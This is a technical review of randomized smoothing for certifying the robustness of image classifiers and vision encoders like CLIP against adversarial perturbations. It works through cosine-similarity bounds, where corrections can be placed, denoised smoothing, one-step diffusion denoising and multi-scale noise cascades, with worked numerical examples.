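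In *Completing the Picture*, Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021) extend the negative results to Euclidean attacks. They find that the certified radius scales as 1/√d for noise that is symmetric around the origin. This is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA), which does not depend on d, because the new bound is relative to the length of the noise. If that length stays fixed, more dimensions leave less noise for each pixel and the radius shrinks. If σ stays fixed, the length grows as √d and cancels the decrease.

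These dimension results limit the radius that a given amount of noise can certify, but they don't give a minimum loss of clean accuracy for Gaussian smoothing at a fixed σ. Protecting against ℓ∞ attacks of the usual size would require so much noise that accuracy would almost certainly collapse, but this doesn't explain why accuracy already falls at σ = 0.25.

### What well-separated classes make possible

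If photographs of different classes were nearly identical, no robust classifier could tell them apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether they are in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For every image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image from another class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes differed by 0.212, compared with a usual attack size of 0.031. In a version of ImageNet restricted to some of its classes, the closest pair differed by 0.180, and the usual attack size was 0.005. The gaps were similar in MNIST and in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, although a few duplicates and very noisy images had to be set aside in SVHN and the restricted ImageNet.

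A classifier can provably be both accurate and robust to attacks smaller than r whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. One such classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible example. A clean panda image is at distance 0 from the panda class and at least 2r from every other class. An attack smaller than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the panda class remains the nearest.

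The theorem's relevance here is limited because it concerns a classifier without smoothing and assumes that the classifier has access to every image a class could contain. Yang and colleagues measured finite datasets, and they acknowledge that closer pairs may exist outside them. Also, a gap of 0.18 in one pixel value guarantees only that two photographs are at least 0.18 apart in Euclidean distance.

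A similar argument works for Gaussian smoothing directly. Suppose the base classifier gives each noisy copy the label of the nearest training photograph. Noise brings a copy closer to another photograph at distance D than to its own original with probability Φ(−D/2σ), because only the noise along the line between them matters. At σ = 0.25 and D = 2.5, this is about 3 in 10 million. Even if all 1.23 million ImageNet photographs were only that far away and belonged to other classes, at least 64% of the copies would keep the correct label. A distance of 2.5 is less than two steps out of 255 per pixel value, and unrelated photographs are roughly 120 apart. The noise doesn't force any errors on the training photographs, except possibly on near-duplicates. However, such a classifier only memorises them and would do badly on new ones.

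The base classifier can compensate for shrinking class regions, so they do not make errors inevitable either. For example, a panda might lie at 0 and gibbons at −1 and 1, with σ = 1. If the panda region ends halfway to each gibbon, at ±0.5, the panda gets only 38% of its votes. If the region extends to ±0.9, the panda gets 63%, and each gibbon still gets 57% of its own votes. At σ = 2, the region has to extend to about ±1.4 for the panda to win a majority. The base classifier then mislabels both gibbons when there is no noise, but the smoothed classifier labels all three animals correctly.

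For any finite set of distinct inputs from two classes and any σ, there is a base classifier whose smoothed version labels every input correctly. This is because Gaussian densities centred on different points are linearly independent, so some base classifier gives the correct class a majority at every input. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, whose theorem covers only classifiers built from the weighted votes of training images. However, the majorities may be tiny. In the example with σ = 2, the panda wins with 51.6% of the vote, and Cohen and colleagues' test would need about 10,000 copies to return an answer.

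The data therefore limit how clear the votes can be. If a panda photograph and a gibbon photograph are a distance D apart, their certified radii can add up to at most D. If a single noisy copy is equally likely to come from either photograph, no model can identify its source with probability above Φ(D/(2σ)). This limit is practically 100% for unrelated photographs. But if the correct caption depends on a faint detail that changes 60 pixel values by 0.05 each, D is about 0.39, and at σ = 0.25 no model can identify the source more than 78% of the time.

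The rest of the loss comes from the model and its training, and the clearest evidence is the large gain from training ResNet-50 on noise. The reason noise-trained networks still lose accuracy is less clear. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained with three robust training methods were much more accurate on training images than on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data is very important.

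Those findings come from networks without Gaussian smoothing. In smoothed networks, poor generalisation cannot explain all of the lost accuracy. When Gao and colleagues increased the noise, accuracy fell on the training images too, and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed, so at high noise levels the networks fail to fit even the images they have seen. Better training or a larger network might correct some of this, but nobody has measured how much of the remaining loss on ImageNet is due to missing information and how much to imperfect learning.

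## What the guarantee says about features, and where a correction may sit

Much of the accuracy loss comes from the model rather than from missing information, so a learned correction might repair it. But the guarantee may not cover the corrected model. Where a correction can go depends on which properties of the encoder the proof uses.

### From noisy features to a guaranteed similarity

Xia and colleagues compare the smoothed encoder's feature for the attacked photograph x′ with z, the original encoder's feature for the clean photograph x with no noise added. Their theorem gives a minimum for the cosine similarity between the two features if the attacker moves the photograph a distance of at most r.

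The proof scores every possible image t by how close its feature is to z:

s(t) = ½(1 + encoder(t) · z).

The dot denotes the dot product, which equals the cosine similarity because both vectors have length 1. The score is 1 if the two features point in the same direction and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The Gaussian robustness score S is the average of this score over the noisy copies of the clean photograph. If the noisy features have a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 to z, S is 0.95.

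An attacker who moves the photograph can lower this average only by a limited amount. The score can be treated as a probability, so that a noisy copy with a score of 0.9 votes "close to z" 90% of the time. S is then the share of votes for "close to z", and it has the same worst case as a classifier's share of votes, which is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) after the move.

Xia and colleagues reach the same formula by a different route. They extend a proof from a 2019 paper by Salman, Li and colleagues, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, which limits how fast the average can change at any point:

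1. Let p be the average score at some image. Differentiating the normal density shows that the slope of p in a direction u is the average of s(x + ε)(ε·u), divided by σ².
2. For a given p, this slope is largest if the score is 1 for the share p of noisy copies that lie furthest in direction u, and 0 for all others. The slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density.
3. The function Φ⁻¹ has the slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at p. Multiplying the two slopes cancels φ, so Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

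Φ⁻¹(p) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Over a distance r it falls by at most r/σ, which gives the worst case above.

The average score at x′ is also ½(1 + smoothed feature of x′ · z), because averaging the dot products gives the same result as averaging the features first. Solving for the dot product gives

smoothed feature of x′ · z ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1.

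The right-hand side is the feature cosine similarity bound. Dividing the left-hand side by the length of the smoothed feature gives the cosine similarity. That length is at most 1, so the division does not reduce a positive left-hand side, and the cosine similarity is at least as large as the bound.

### Why the bound must be positive

The last step fails for negative numbers, because dividing them by a length below 1 makes them more negative. Suppose z is (1, 0) and the attack sends half of the noisy copies to (−0.1, 0.995) and half to (−0.1, −0.995). The smoothed feature is (−0.1, 0), so its dot product with z is −0.1. But it points in the opposite direction to z, so their cosine similarity is −1 and a lower bound of −0.1 would be false.

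The theorem therefore requires a positive bound, so r must be below σΦ⁻¹(S). The latest version of Xia and colleagues' paper states this condition, but the first version omits it. The first version also reports negative average bounds for CLIP-B/16 on 100 ImageNet photographs: −0.06 for attacks of length 0.5 at σ = 0.25, and −0.132 for attacks of length 0.75 at σ = 0.5. Some of its positive averages may include photographs with negative bounds. The correct entry for such a photograph is −1, which is no guarantee.

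When the bound is positive, it is somewhat pessimistic. An encoder that outputs only z and −z can reach the lowest possible dot product, but its smoothed feature still points exactly along z. The cosine similarity could equal the bound only if the smoothed feature had length 1, which would require all noisy features to be the same. Such an encoder gives practically every image the same feature, so an attack cannot lower the feature's similarity to z.

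### Fidelity at zero, robustness further out

At r = 0 the bound is 2S − 1, the mean cosine similarity between the noisy features and the clean feature. The theorem therefore also guarantees that, on an unattacked photograph, the smoothed feature is at least this similar to the feature the original encoder produces without noise. The true similarity is often higher, because scatter among the noisy features lowers the mean similarity without changing the direction of their average.

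Xia and colleagues summarise the bound by the largest attack for which it stays at 0.5 or above:

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)).

For a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × (1.645 − 0.674), or about 0.243. If σ doubles to 0.5, the mean can fall to about 0.754 before the radius drops below 0.243. The table compares the bounds in these two cases.

| Attack length r | σ = 0.25, mean cosine 0.90 | σ = 0.5, mean cosine 0.754 |
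|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.243 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.13 |

Both columns have the same radius, but the model with less noise has much better fidelity on clean photographs and a higher bound for small attacks. The model with more noise has a higher bound only for attacks longer than 0.243. The radius alone is therefore not enough to choose σ.

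The first version's measurements for CLIP-B/16 show a similar trade-off. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the average radius only from 0.31 to 0.33. If all 100 photographs behaved alike, the average bounds would imply that the mean cosine similarity falls from about 0.94 to about 0.81, a considerable loss of fidelity for almost no gain in radius. The revised version's results imply much lower similarities for unrepaired CLIP at σ = 0.25, so the two versions' figures are not comparable. The revised version's ablation uses the larger CLIP-L/14, which may explain part of the difference.

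At a cosine similarity of 0.5, the feature has turned by 60 degrees, which can be enough to change the answer. Even if a panda's clean feature coincides with the panda reference vector, the boundary is only 45 degrees away when the gibbon reference vector is at right angles to it. A threshold of 0.5 protects the answer here only if the two reference vectors are at least 120 degrees apart. Certifying an answer therefore requires a threshold that depends on the head. The theorem also covers only the feature's direction, so it does not guarantee the answer when the head's output depends on the feature's length.

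Evaluators can compute S for clean test photographs, but an operator who receives a photograph that may be under attack doesn't have z. The operator can still apply the theorem with the received photograph in the role of x. For S = 0.95, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the received photograph's noise-free feature must lie within about 38 degrees of the unattacked original's smoothed feature and within about 26 degrees of the received photograph's smoothed feature, so the two smoothed features are at most about 64 degrees apart. If the attack has lowered S at the received photograph, the limit is looser but still valid.

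### Stability without fidelity

The operator's guarantee compares one smoothed feature with another, so it limits how much an attacker can change the feature but not how much the noise has already changed it. Two earlier methods give the same type of guarantee.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) covers models that sort inputs into classes they never saw in training. Such a model averages the features of a few labelled examples into a prototype for each class, then picks the class with the nearest prototype. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues prove that the smoothed feature, an average of unit-length noisy features, is Lipschitz with constant √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. At σ = 0.25, an attack of length 0.1 can therefore move the smoothed feature by at most 0.32.

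The proof starts from the slope of the smoothed feature in a direction u, which is the average of encoder(x + ε)(ε·u) divided by σ². Every feature has length 1, so the length of this average can't exceed the average of |ε·u|, which is σ√(2/π).

If the smoothed feature is a distance γ from the nearest boundary between classes, no attack shorter than γσ/0.80 can change the answer. However, the formula that Pautov and colleagues print for γ is wrong. For a smoothed feature g and the two nearest prototypes c₁ and c₂, the distance to the boundary between them is

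γ = (‖c₂ − g‖² − ‖c₁ − g‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖),

but they square ‖c₂ − c₁‖ in the denominator. If the prototypes are less than 1 apart, their formula overstates the certified radius.

The constant 0.80/σ is also the steepest slope that Xia and colleagues' bound can have. The bound is much flatter when S is high, so it is stronger than a straight line with that slope. With a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the straight line guarantees a dot product with z of at least 0.90 − 0.32 = 0.58, while the curved bound guarantees at least 0.79.

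*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the average of the model's outputs on the noisy copies with the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of them. The method works for outputs that cannot be averaged, such as sets, as long as some measure of distance between them obeys the triangle inequality. Moving a few outputs far away can move an average but does not move this centre.

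To certify an attack of length r, Kumar and Goldstein draw a second ball around the centre, with a radius R just large enough to hold more than a share Φ(r/σ) of the noisy outputs. For r = σ, that share is 84%. By the worst-case formula for votes, this ball still holds more than half of the outputs after the attack. The smallest ball that holds at least half of the attacked input's outputs therefore has a radius of at most R. Since one ball holds more than half of these outputs and the other holds at least half, the two must share an output, so their centres are at most 2R apart.

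Finding the smallest ball exactly can take too much computation, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the sampled output with the lowest median distance to the others, and the limit becomes 3R. For cosine distance, which is one minus cosine similarity, the limit rises to 10R. This is because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle, so it obeys the triangle inequality only with an extra factor of 2. Since cosine distance is never more than 2, the guarantee is informative only if nearly all noisy features have a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the centre.

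Neither method certifies how close the smoothed output is to the original model's. Kumar and Goldstein measure this distance, which they call the smoothing error. In a test with a pretrained face detector, they certified that the box drawn around a face would keep at least 80% overlap under attacks of length up to 0.5, with σ equal to half the attack length. The median smoothing error over 50 photographs was well below the certified limit. This is good evidence that the smoothed output stays close to the original for this detector at these noise levels, but the certificate would be just as strong for a detector with a large smoothing error.

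A feature can be stable without being useful. Suppose an encoder outputs (1, 0) for every photograph. No attack can change its output, so both methods would certify it perfectly, but a head that receives this feature must give every photograph the same answer.

Xia and colleagues' theorem has the same weakness if the original encoder is constant, because S is then 1. Its advantage is that z comes from the original encoder. If that encoder is useful and a correction makes its output constant, the corrected features will be far from z on most photographs and the bound will be low.

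Their own measurements show that feature stability is a poor guide to accuracy. The revised version reports the similarity between clean and attacked features from the same encoder. On LLaVA's visual questions under M-Attack, with smoothing and the learned corrections, this similarity is 0.925 for the adversarially trained encoder TeCoA and 0.682 for the original encoder. But LLaVA answers 32% of the questions correctly with TeCoA and 47% with the original encoder. TeCoA was already less accurate before any attack, and keeping its features stable also preserves the errors they caused before the attack.

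### Corrections applied to each noisy copy

The proof requires only that the encoder process each noisy copy separately, apply the same function to all of them, and output a feature of length 1. The clean feature z only has to stay fixed. A correction can therefore go anywhere between the noisy copy and the average, with the encoder and correction together replacing the encoder in the proof.

| Where the correction acts | What the guarantee requires |
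|---|---|
| On a noisy copy or its feature, before averaging | A new value of S and features of length 1 |
| On several noisy copies together | The same, with a larger r in the formula |
| On the averaged feature | A limit on how much the correction magnifies differences |
| On the noise-free input | A new proof |

A denoiser sits before the encoder and a residual mapper sits after it. Both meet the first condition if they receive nothing but the noisy copy and, optionally, σ, which is the same for every input. A denoiser may also draw random numbers, as long as they do not depend on the noise-free input. The score of a noisy copy is then averaged over those numbers and still lies between 0 and 1.

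Evaluators must compute S again for the corrected system, because the theorem doesn't rule out a correction that makes S worse. They must also keep comparing with z from the original encoder, as Xia and colleagues do. If they used the corrected system's own clean feature instead, a mapper that always outputs the same vector would get a perfect score.

The guarantee requires features of length 1, but a residual mapper adds a vector to the feature, which usually changes its length. Suppose z is (1, 0), and the corrected feature is (1, 0) for 90% of the noisy copies and (0, 20) for the rest. The mean cosine similarity to z is 0.90, so the formula gives a lower bound of 0.90 for an unattacked photograph. But the average feature is (0.9, 2), whose cosine similarity to z is only 0.41, because the few long vectors dominate the average.

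Rescaling every corrected feature to length 1 before averaging solves this problem. Xia and colleagues' equations for the corrected encoder omit this step in both versions. Their reported certificates hold if their code performs it. Otherwise the theorem does not guarantee them, though the error is probably small as long as the mapper changes all lengths by about the same factor.

Some corrections might combine several noisy copies before averaging, for example by letting the copies exchange information through attention layers. The system's input is then n photographs side by side, and an attack of length r shifts each of them. The combined shift has length r√n, which must replace r in the guarantee's formula. With eight copies, the radius shrinks from 0.243 to about 0.086 unless the exchange raises S enough to compensate.

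### Corrections applied to the average

A correction after the averaging would run only once per photograph, and its input would contain much less scatter. However, the guarantee would not cover its output. The theorem guarantees that the averaged feature stays close to z, but a network can turn a small difference in its input into a large one in its output.

The correction therefore needs its own Lipschitz constant K. If it magnifies distances by at most a factor of K, Pautov and colleagues' result implies that an attack of length r moves the corrected feature by at most 0.80Kr/σ. Suppose the corrected feature of a clean photograph is 0.2 from z. With K = 1, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the attack adds at most 0.32, so the attacked feature stays within 0.52 of z and has a cosine similarity with it of at least 0.85. With K = 3, the distance could reach 1.16. This exceeds the length of z, which is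 1, so the corrected feature might point in any direction.

For a plain network, multiplying the largest magnification of each layer gives a valid K, but the product is usually far too large to be useful. Rescaling the averaged feature to length 1 and rotating it need no such calculation, because rescaling does not change the feature's direction and rotation preserves lengths and the angles between features.

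### Corrections that see the noise-free input

A skip connection carries information around part of a network. If it carries the noise-free photograph or its feature past the noise, clean accuracy can improve easily, because the original encoder works well on clean photographs. But during an attack, the same connection carries the attacked feature past the noise.

Suppose a skip connection makes the system output the midpoint between the smoothed feature and the noise-free feature. An attack may leave the smoothed feature at (0.8, 0) but turn the noise-free one from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). The midpoint is then (−0.1, 0), which points away from the correct feature. The proof fails here because it requires noisy copies of the clean and attacked inputs to pass through the same function, and the skip connection lets the attack change that function.

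A guarantee is still simple to prove after adding a skip connection with a small weight w. In the worst case, the noise-free feature becomes −z, so the dot product with z is at least (1 − w) times the old bound, minus w. With w = 0.1, a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the guaranteed value falls from 0.79 to 0.61. On clean photographs, the average dot product rises only from 0.90 to 0.91, which is too small a gain to justify the weaker guarantee.

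The same objection applies to a detector that switches off the noise for inputs that look unattacked and to a correction that adjusts its weights to each photograph. In both cases, the attacker can influence the function that processes the noisy copies.

Input-dependent noise is a less obvious example. Some photographs tolerate much more noise than others, so Alfarra and colleagues proposed in *Data Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) to choose σ for each input to maximise its certified radius. But an attacked photograph may get a different σ from the clean one, and the usual proof covers only a shift of the noise, not a change in its width.

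In high dimensions, even a small change in the noise width σ matters. For a 224-by-224 photograph at σ = 0.25, a 1% rise in σ lengthens the noise vector by about 0.97, more than five times the standard deviation of its length. The distributions of noisy copies at the two widths hardly overlap, so an encoder could work well on one and arbitrarily badly on the other. A 0.1% change shifts the length by about half a standard deviation, and the distributions still overlap substantially.

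Alfarra and colleagues recognised that the usual certificate doesn't apply, so they added a memory that stores certified inputs and keeps later answers consistent with them. That makes the certificates valid, but the operator has to maintain the store, and an answer can depend on which inputs came earlier. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník and colleagues later argued that several proposed methods for input-dependent noise lack a valid guarantee. They also proved that σ may vary only slowly from one input to the next, with a stricter limit in higher dimensions. They constructed a valid scheme within this limit, but it leaves little room to adapt σ to each photograph.

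An operator can still choose σ based on properties that the attacker cannot change. If the attack alters only pixel values, σ may depend on the image's size or the task.

### Noise added at a hidden layer

Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) also considered adding noise after an early layer of the network instead of to the pixels. Any correction before that layer receives the input without noise. The guarantee then depends on how much the layers before the noise can magnify a change to the pixels.

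If they magnify distances by at most K, an attack of length r at the pixels has a length of at most Kr where the noise enters. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the bound becomes

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Kr/σ) − 1,

with σ now measured in the units of the hidden layer. For the same S and σ = 0.25, the radius of 0.243 drops to 0.024 if K is 10. Lecuyer and colleagues limited K by controlling the weights of the layers before the noise during training. A pretrained encoder has no such control, although K is easy to calculate if the noise comes directly after a single linear layer.

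Scaling up the hidden features to make the noise relatively smaller doesn't help, because K grows by the same factor. If the first layer only rotates its input, K is 1, and noise after the layer has the same effect as noise at the pixels. Moving the noise improves the guarantee only if S rises enough to more than offset the change in K/σ. That can happen if the early layers remove detail that the encoder doesn't need while preserving the differences it uses. A denoiser placed before the noise would have to satisfy the same limit on K, and it would have no Gaussian noise to remove.

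## Removing the noise before the encoder with a denoiser

A denoiser is a network that takes a noisy copy of a photograph and estimates the clean original. If it works well, the encoder gets an input much like its training photographs and doesn't need to be retrained. As long as the denoiser handles each noisy copy separately, the guarantee covers the denoiser and encoder together.

### Training a denoiser for a frozen classifier

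Salman and colleagues call this arrangement denoised smoothing. They keep the weights of a pretrained classifier f fixed and train a separate denoiser D for each noise level. The smoothed classifier takes the majority vote of f(D(x + ε)) over the noisy copies x + ε.

Earlier defences also put denoisers in front of classifiers, but they tried to remove the attacker's perturbation, and stronger attacks soon broke them. Here the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, which developers can generate in whatever quantity they need for training.

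Salman and colleagues compared two training losses. The pixel loss is the average of the squared error

‖D(x + ε) − x‖².

A denoiser minimises expected squared error by returning the average of all clean photographs that could have produced the noisy copy, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one pixel is dark (0.2) in pandas and light (0.8) in gibbons, and a noisy copy has a 60% chance of coming from a panda. The best output is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, a grey that occurs in neither animal. Its expected squared error is 0.086, compared with 0.144 for an output of 0.2. The classifier's training images did not contain this grey at that pixel, so its output is hard to predict.

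The stability loss is computed from the classifier's output instead of the pixels. The frozen classifier first labels the clean photograph. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the same label after denoising, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 30% gives 1.20. Because the target is the classifier's own label, the denoiser also learns to preserve the classifier's mistakes.

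Training on the stability loss requires gradients through the classifier, which the user of a commercial service can't obtain. Salman and colleagues therefore trained the denoiser with surrogate classifiers, hoping it would also work with the service's own classifier. They used 14 surrogates for CIFAR-10 and three ResNets for ImageNet, and applied the method to image classification services from Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai. Classifying each noisy copy takes one call to the service.

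On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and access to the classifier, the stability loss gave higher certified accuracy than the pixel loss, with or without stability fine-tuning. At radius 0.25, the best denoiser raised certified accuracy from 7% to 56%, close to the 59% of a noise-trained network. On ImageNet, training on the stability loss from scratch needed too much computation, so Salman and colleagues tried only the pixel loss, with and without stability fine-tuning. The table gives their ImageNet results for ResNet-50. Each cell shows smoothed clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at the given radius.

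| Radius | Denoiser trained with surrogates | Denoiser trained with the classifier itself | Noise-trained network, no denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69%, 48% | 67%, 50% | 70%, 62% |
| 0.5 | 56%, 31% | 60%, 33% | 70%, 52% |
| 1.0 | 34%, 12% | 38%, 14% | 62%, 39% |
| 1.5 | 30%, 4% | 38%, 6% | 50%, 29% |

In the row for radius 0.5, smoothed clean accuracy is 12% without a denoiser. The better denoiser raises it to 60%, which closes about five sixths of the gap to the noise-trained network. The denoiser falls further behind at larger radii, which need more noise. Certified accuracy also lags more than clean accuracy. At radius 0.25, clean accuracy is almost equal for the two methods, but certified accuracy is 12 points lower with the denoiser, so the classifier's votes must be less clear even where the winning class is right.

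At radius 0.5, access to the classifier raises certified accuracy only from 31% to 33% on ImageNet, but from 20% to 41% on CIFAR-10. Perhaps the ImageNet surrogates were more similar to the classifier they replaced.

### Denoising with one step of a diffusion model

Salman and colleagues used two common denoising networks, DnCNN and MemNet, and expected better denoisers to improve their results. Diffusion models soon provided them. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to undo noise. In training, it receives a photograph x mixed with noise,

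x_t = √ᾱ x + √(1 − ᾱ) ε, where ε ~ N(0, I),

and learns to estimate ε. The number ᾱ falls from nearly 1 at the first timestep t to nearly 0 at the last. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each timestep.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a pretrained diffusion model in front of a pretrained classifier and trained neither of them further. The only difficulty is that smoothing adds noise to the photograph at full strength, while the diffusion model expects a photograph scaled down by √ᾱ. Multiplying the noisy copy by √ᾱ gives √ᾱ x plus noise with standard deviation √ᾱ σ. This matches the model's training inputs if √ᾱ σ = √(1 − ᾱ), which means

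σ² = (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ, or ᾱ = 1/(1 + σ²).

σ has to be in the diffusion model's units. Many of these models use pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.5. The matching timestep is then the one where ᾱ = 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. In a common schedule with 1,000 timesteps, where the variance of the noise added per step rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, ᾱ falls to 0.8 at about timestep 145. Forgetting to double σ would give timestep 74, where the model is trained to remove only half as much noise as the copy contains.

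The model now estimates the noise once. Subtracting the estimate and undoing the scaling gives the denoised photograph:

D(x + δ) = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ) ε̂)/√ᾱ,

where δ is the smoothing noise and ε̂ the estimate. For example, take a pixel with the value 0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1, to which the noise adds 0.3. Scaling turns the noisy value of 0.5 into 0.447. If the model estimates ε̂ = 0.58, the output is (0.447 − 0.447 × 0.58)/0.894 = 0.21, very close to the original.

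On ImageNet, this combination certifies 71% of photographs at radius 0.5, so smoothed clean accuracy at the same noise level is at least 71%. Carlini and colleagues report that this is 14 points higher than the best earlier certified defence and 30 points higher than denoised smoothing. It is 38 points higher than the 33% that Salman and colleagues list for ResNet-50.

The diffusion model accounts for only part of the improvement, because the classifier improved too. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a pretrained BEiT-large classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs. If Carlini and colleagues' classifier was equally accurate, the noise and the imperfect denoising together lowered its accuracy by at most about 18 percentage points at this noise level.

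### Why more denoising steps can lower accuracy

A diffusion model normally removes noise one step at a time, so denoising from timestep 145 would take 145 runs of the network for each noisy copy, or 1.45 million runs for 10,000 copies of a photograph. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the errors of the steps also accumulate, and the result can differ substantially from the clean photograph. Covariate shift means that a model receives inputs unlike its training data, as a classifier does when denoised images differ from real photographs.

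Additional denoising steps also make the output more variable because they introduce fresh noise, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) attributes part of the difference between methods to this. Even a perfect many-step sampler would have this problem, because it picks at random among the clean photographs that could have produced the noisy copy, in proportion to their probabilities. If a copy is 70% likely to come from a panda and 30% likely to come from a gibbon, the sampler returns a gibbon in 30% of its runs. One-step denoising gives the same output every time for that copy, and a good classifier can label that output as a panda.

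Suppose that, judging from the noisy image alone, 80% of a panda photograph's noisy copies have a 70% chance of showing a panda, and the other 20% have a 40% chance. With one-step denoising and an ideal classifier, "panda" gets 80% of the votes. With the sampler it gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64%, which reduces the certified radius at σ = 0.5 from 0.42 to 0.18.

Running the sampler several times on each noisy copy and taking the majority label reduces the randomness. With five runs, the majority label is "panda" for 84% of the first kind of copy and 32% of the second. The overall share of "panda" labels rises to 73% and the radius to 0.31, but this takes five times the computation.

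*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* compared its own method with DensePure, an earlier one, on 250 ImageNet photographs with σ = 1, 1.5 and 2. Both methods vote over several denoising runs. For both, using five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered what the paper calls clean accuracy. The proposed explanation is that voting strengthens the leading class, which helps on easy images, where that class is usually right.

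The drop makes sense if "clean accuracy" here means noisy accuracy, measured on single draws of the smoothing noise. Suppose half of the photographs in a test set are classified correctly on 95% of runs and the other half on 30%. A majority vote over five runs changes these rates to almost 100% and 16%, so the average falls from 62.5% to 58%, even though the certified radii grow for the first half. The complete smoothed model loses no accuracy in this example, because its vote over many noisy copies was already wrong for the second half.

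When a noisy image could have come from several different photographs, one-step denoising produces something close to their average, which looks blurred. Denoising in many steps produces a sharp image, so it can help a classifier that handles blurred images badly, if the gain outweighs the randomness that the extra steps add.

### Plausible pictures of the wrong class

A sharp picture can also be worse than a blurred one, because the denoiser may fill in a convincing animal of the wrong species. In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) divide a smoothed classifier's errors into two types based on the winning class's share of the votes. They call an error over-smoothing if this share is at or below a threshold and over-confidence if it is above.

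Over-smoothing is partly unavoidable because heavier noise destroys information about the class. When this happens, a denoiser that works well produces varied images, and the votes spread over many classes. The operator can then tell from the winning class's low share of the votes that the answer is unreliable.

Over-confidence gives no such warning. Suppose a panda sits in a green meadow, and noise of σ = 1 hides the animal but not the colour of the meadow. If most meadows in the diffusion model's training images contained cows, the model may generate a cow for 85% of the noisy copies. These images look like real photographs, and the classifier correctly labels them as cows. Sampling more noisy copies only strengthens the evidence for the wrong answer, which receives a certified radius of 1.04. Jeong and Shin name backgrounds as one source of this bias, which they consider a fault of the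 model, separate from the loss of information.

### A cascade of noise levels

Choosing σ separately for each photograph would reduce over-smoothing but invalidate the usual certificate. Jeong and Shin solve this by basing the choice on smoothed votes, which a small attack can change only by a limited amount.

Their cascade starts with the highest noise level. If one class gets more than a set share of the votes (here, half), the cascade returns that class. Otherwise it tries the next lower noise level, and it abstains if no class passes the threshold at any level. Salman and colleagues would need a separate denoiser for each level, but one diffusion model can handle every level because it learns to remove noise of every strength.

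If the cascade stops at level σ_k, no attack shorter than R can change its answer, where R is the smallest of these numbers:

- σ_k Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the winner's share of the votes at σ_k;
- σ_j Φ⁻¹(1 − q_j) for every higher level σ_j, where q_j is the largest share of any other class at that level.

In practice p is a lower confidence limit and q_j an upper one. The invented example below ignores this sampling error.

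| Noise level | "Panda" | "Gibbon" | Result | Limit on the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 45% | 40% | no majority, continue | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 30% | no majority, continue | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 5% | return "panda" | 0.32 |

The certified radius is 0.25. A longer attack might raise the gibbon class's share above one half at σ = 1, and the cascade would then stop there with the wrong answer. A single classifier with σ = 0.25 would certify a radius of 0.32, so the cascade's radius for this photograph is slightly smaller. But photographs with a majority class at σ = 1 keep the large radii that only heavy noise can certify.

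A confident mistake at a high noise level makes the cascade stop before it reaches the level that would give the right answer. In the meadow example, it returns "cow" at σ = 1 and never tries σ = 0.25. Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tune the diffusion model, which they call diffusion calibration. The fine-tuning rewards consistent outputs if the original photograph is recoverable from the noisy copy, and varied outputs if it isn't. If calibration reduced the share of cows from 85% to 40%, with the rest spread over other animals, the cascade would continue to a level where the panda is visible. They leave the classifier, which may be much larger than the diffusion model, unchanged.

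In one comparison with an ordinary smoothed classifier that uses a diffusion denoiser and a single noise level, the cascade raises clean accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2 from 12.6% to 14.1%. Certifying a radius of 2 takes σ above 0.5 even with 100,000 unanimous copies, so the baseline had to use heavy noise on every photograph. A single classifier with little noise would also have had much better clean accuracy than 30.6%, but it could not certify anything at radius 2. The cascade improves clean accuracy while still certifying at that radius, but it needs more computation because a difficult photograph requires a fresh set of noisy copies at every noise level.

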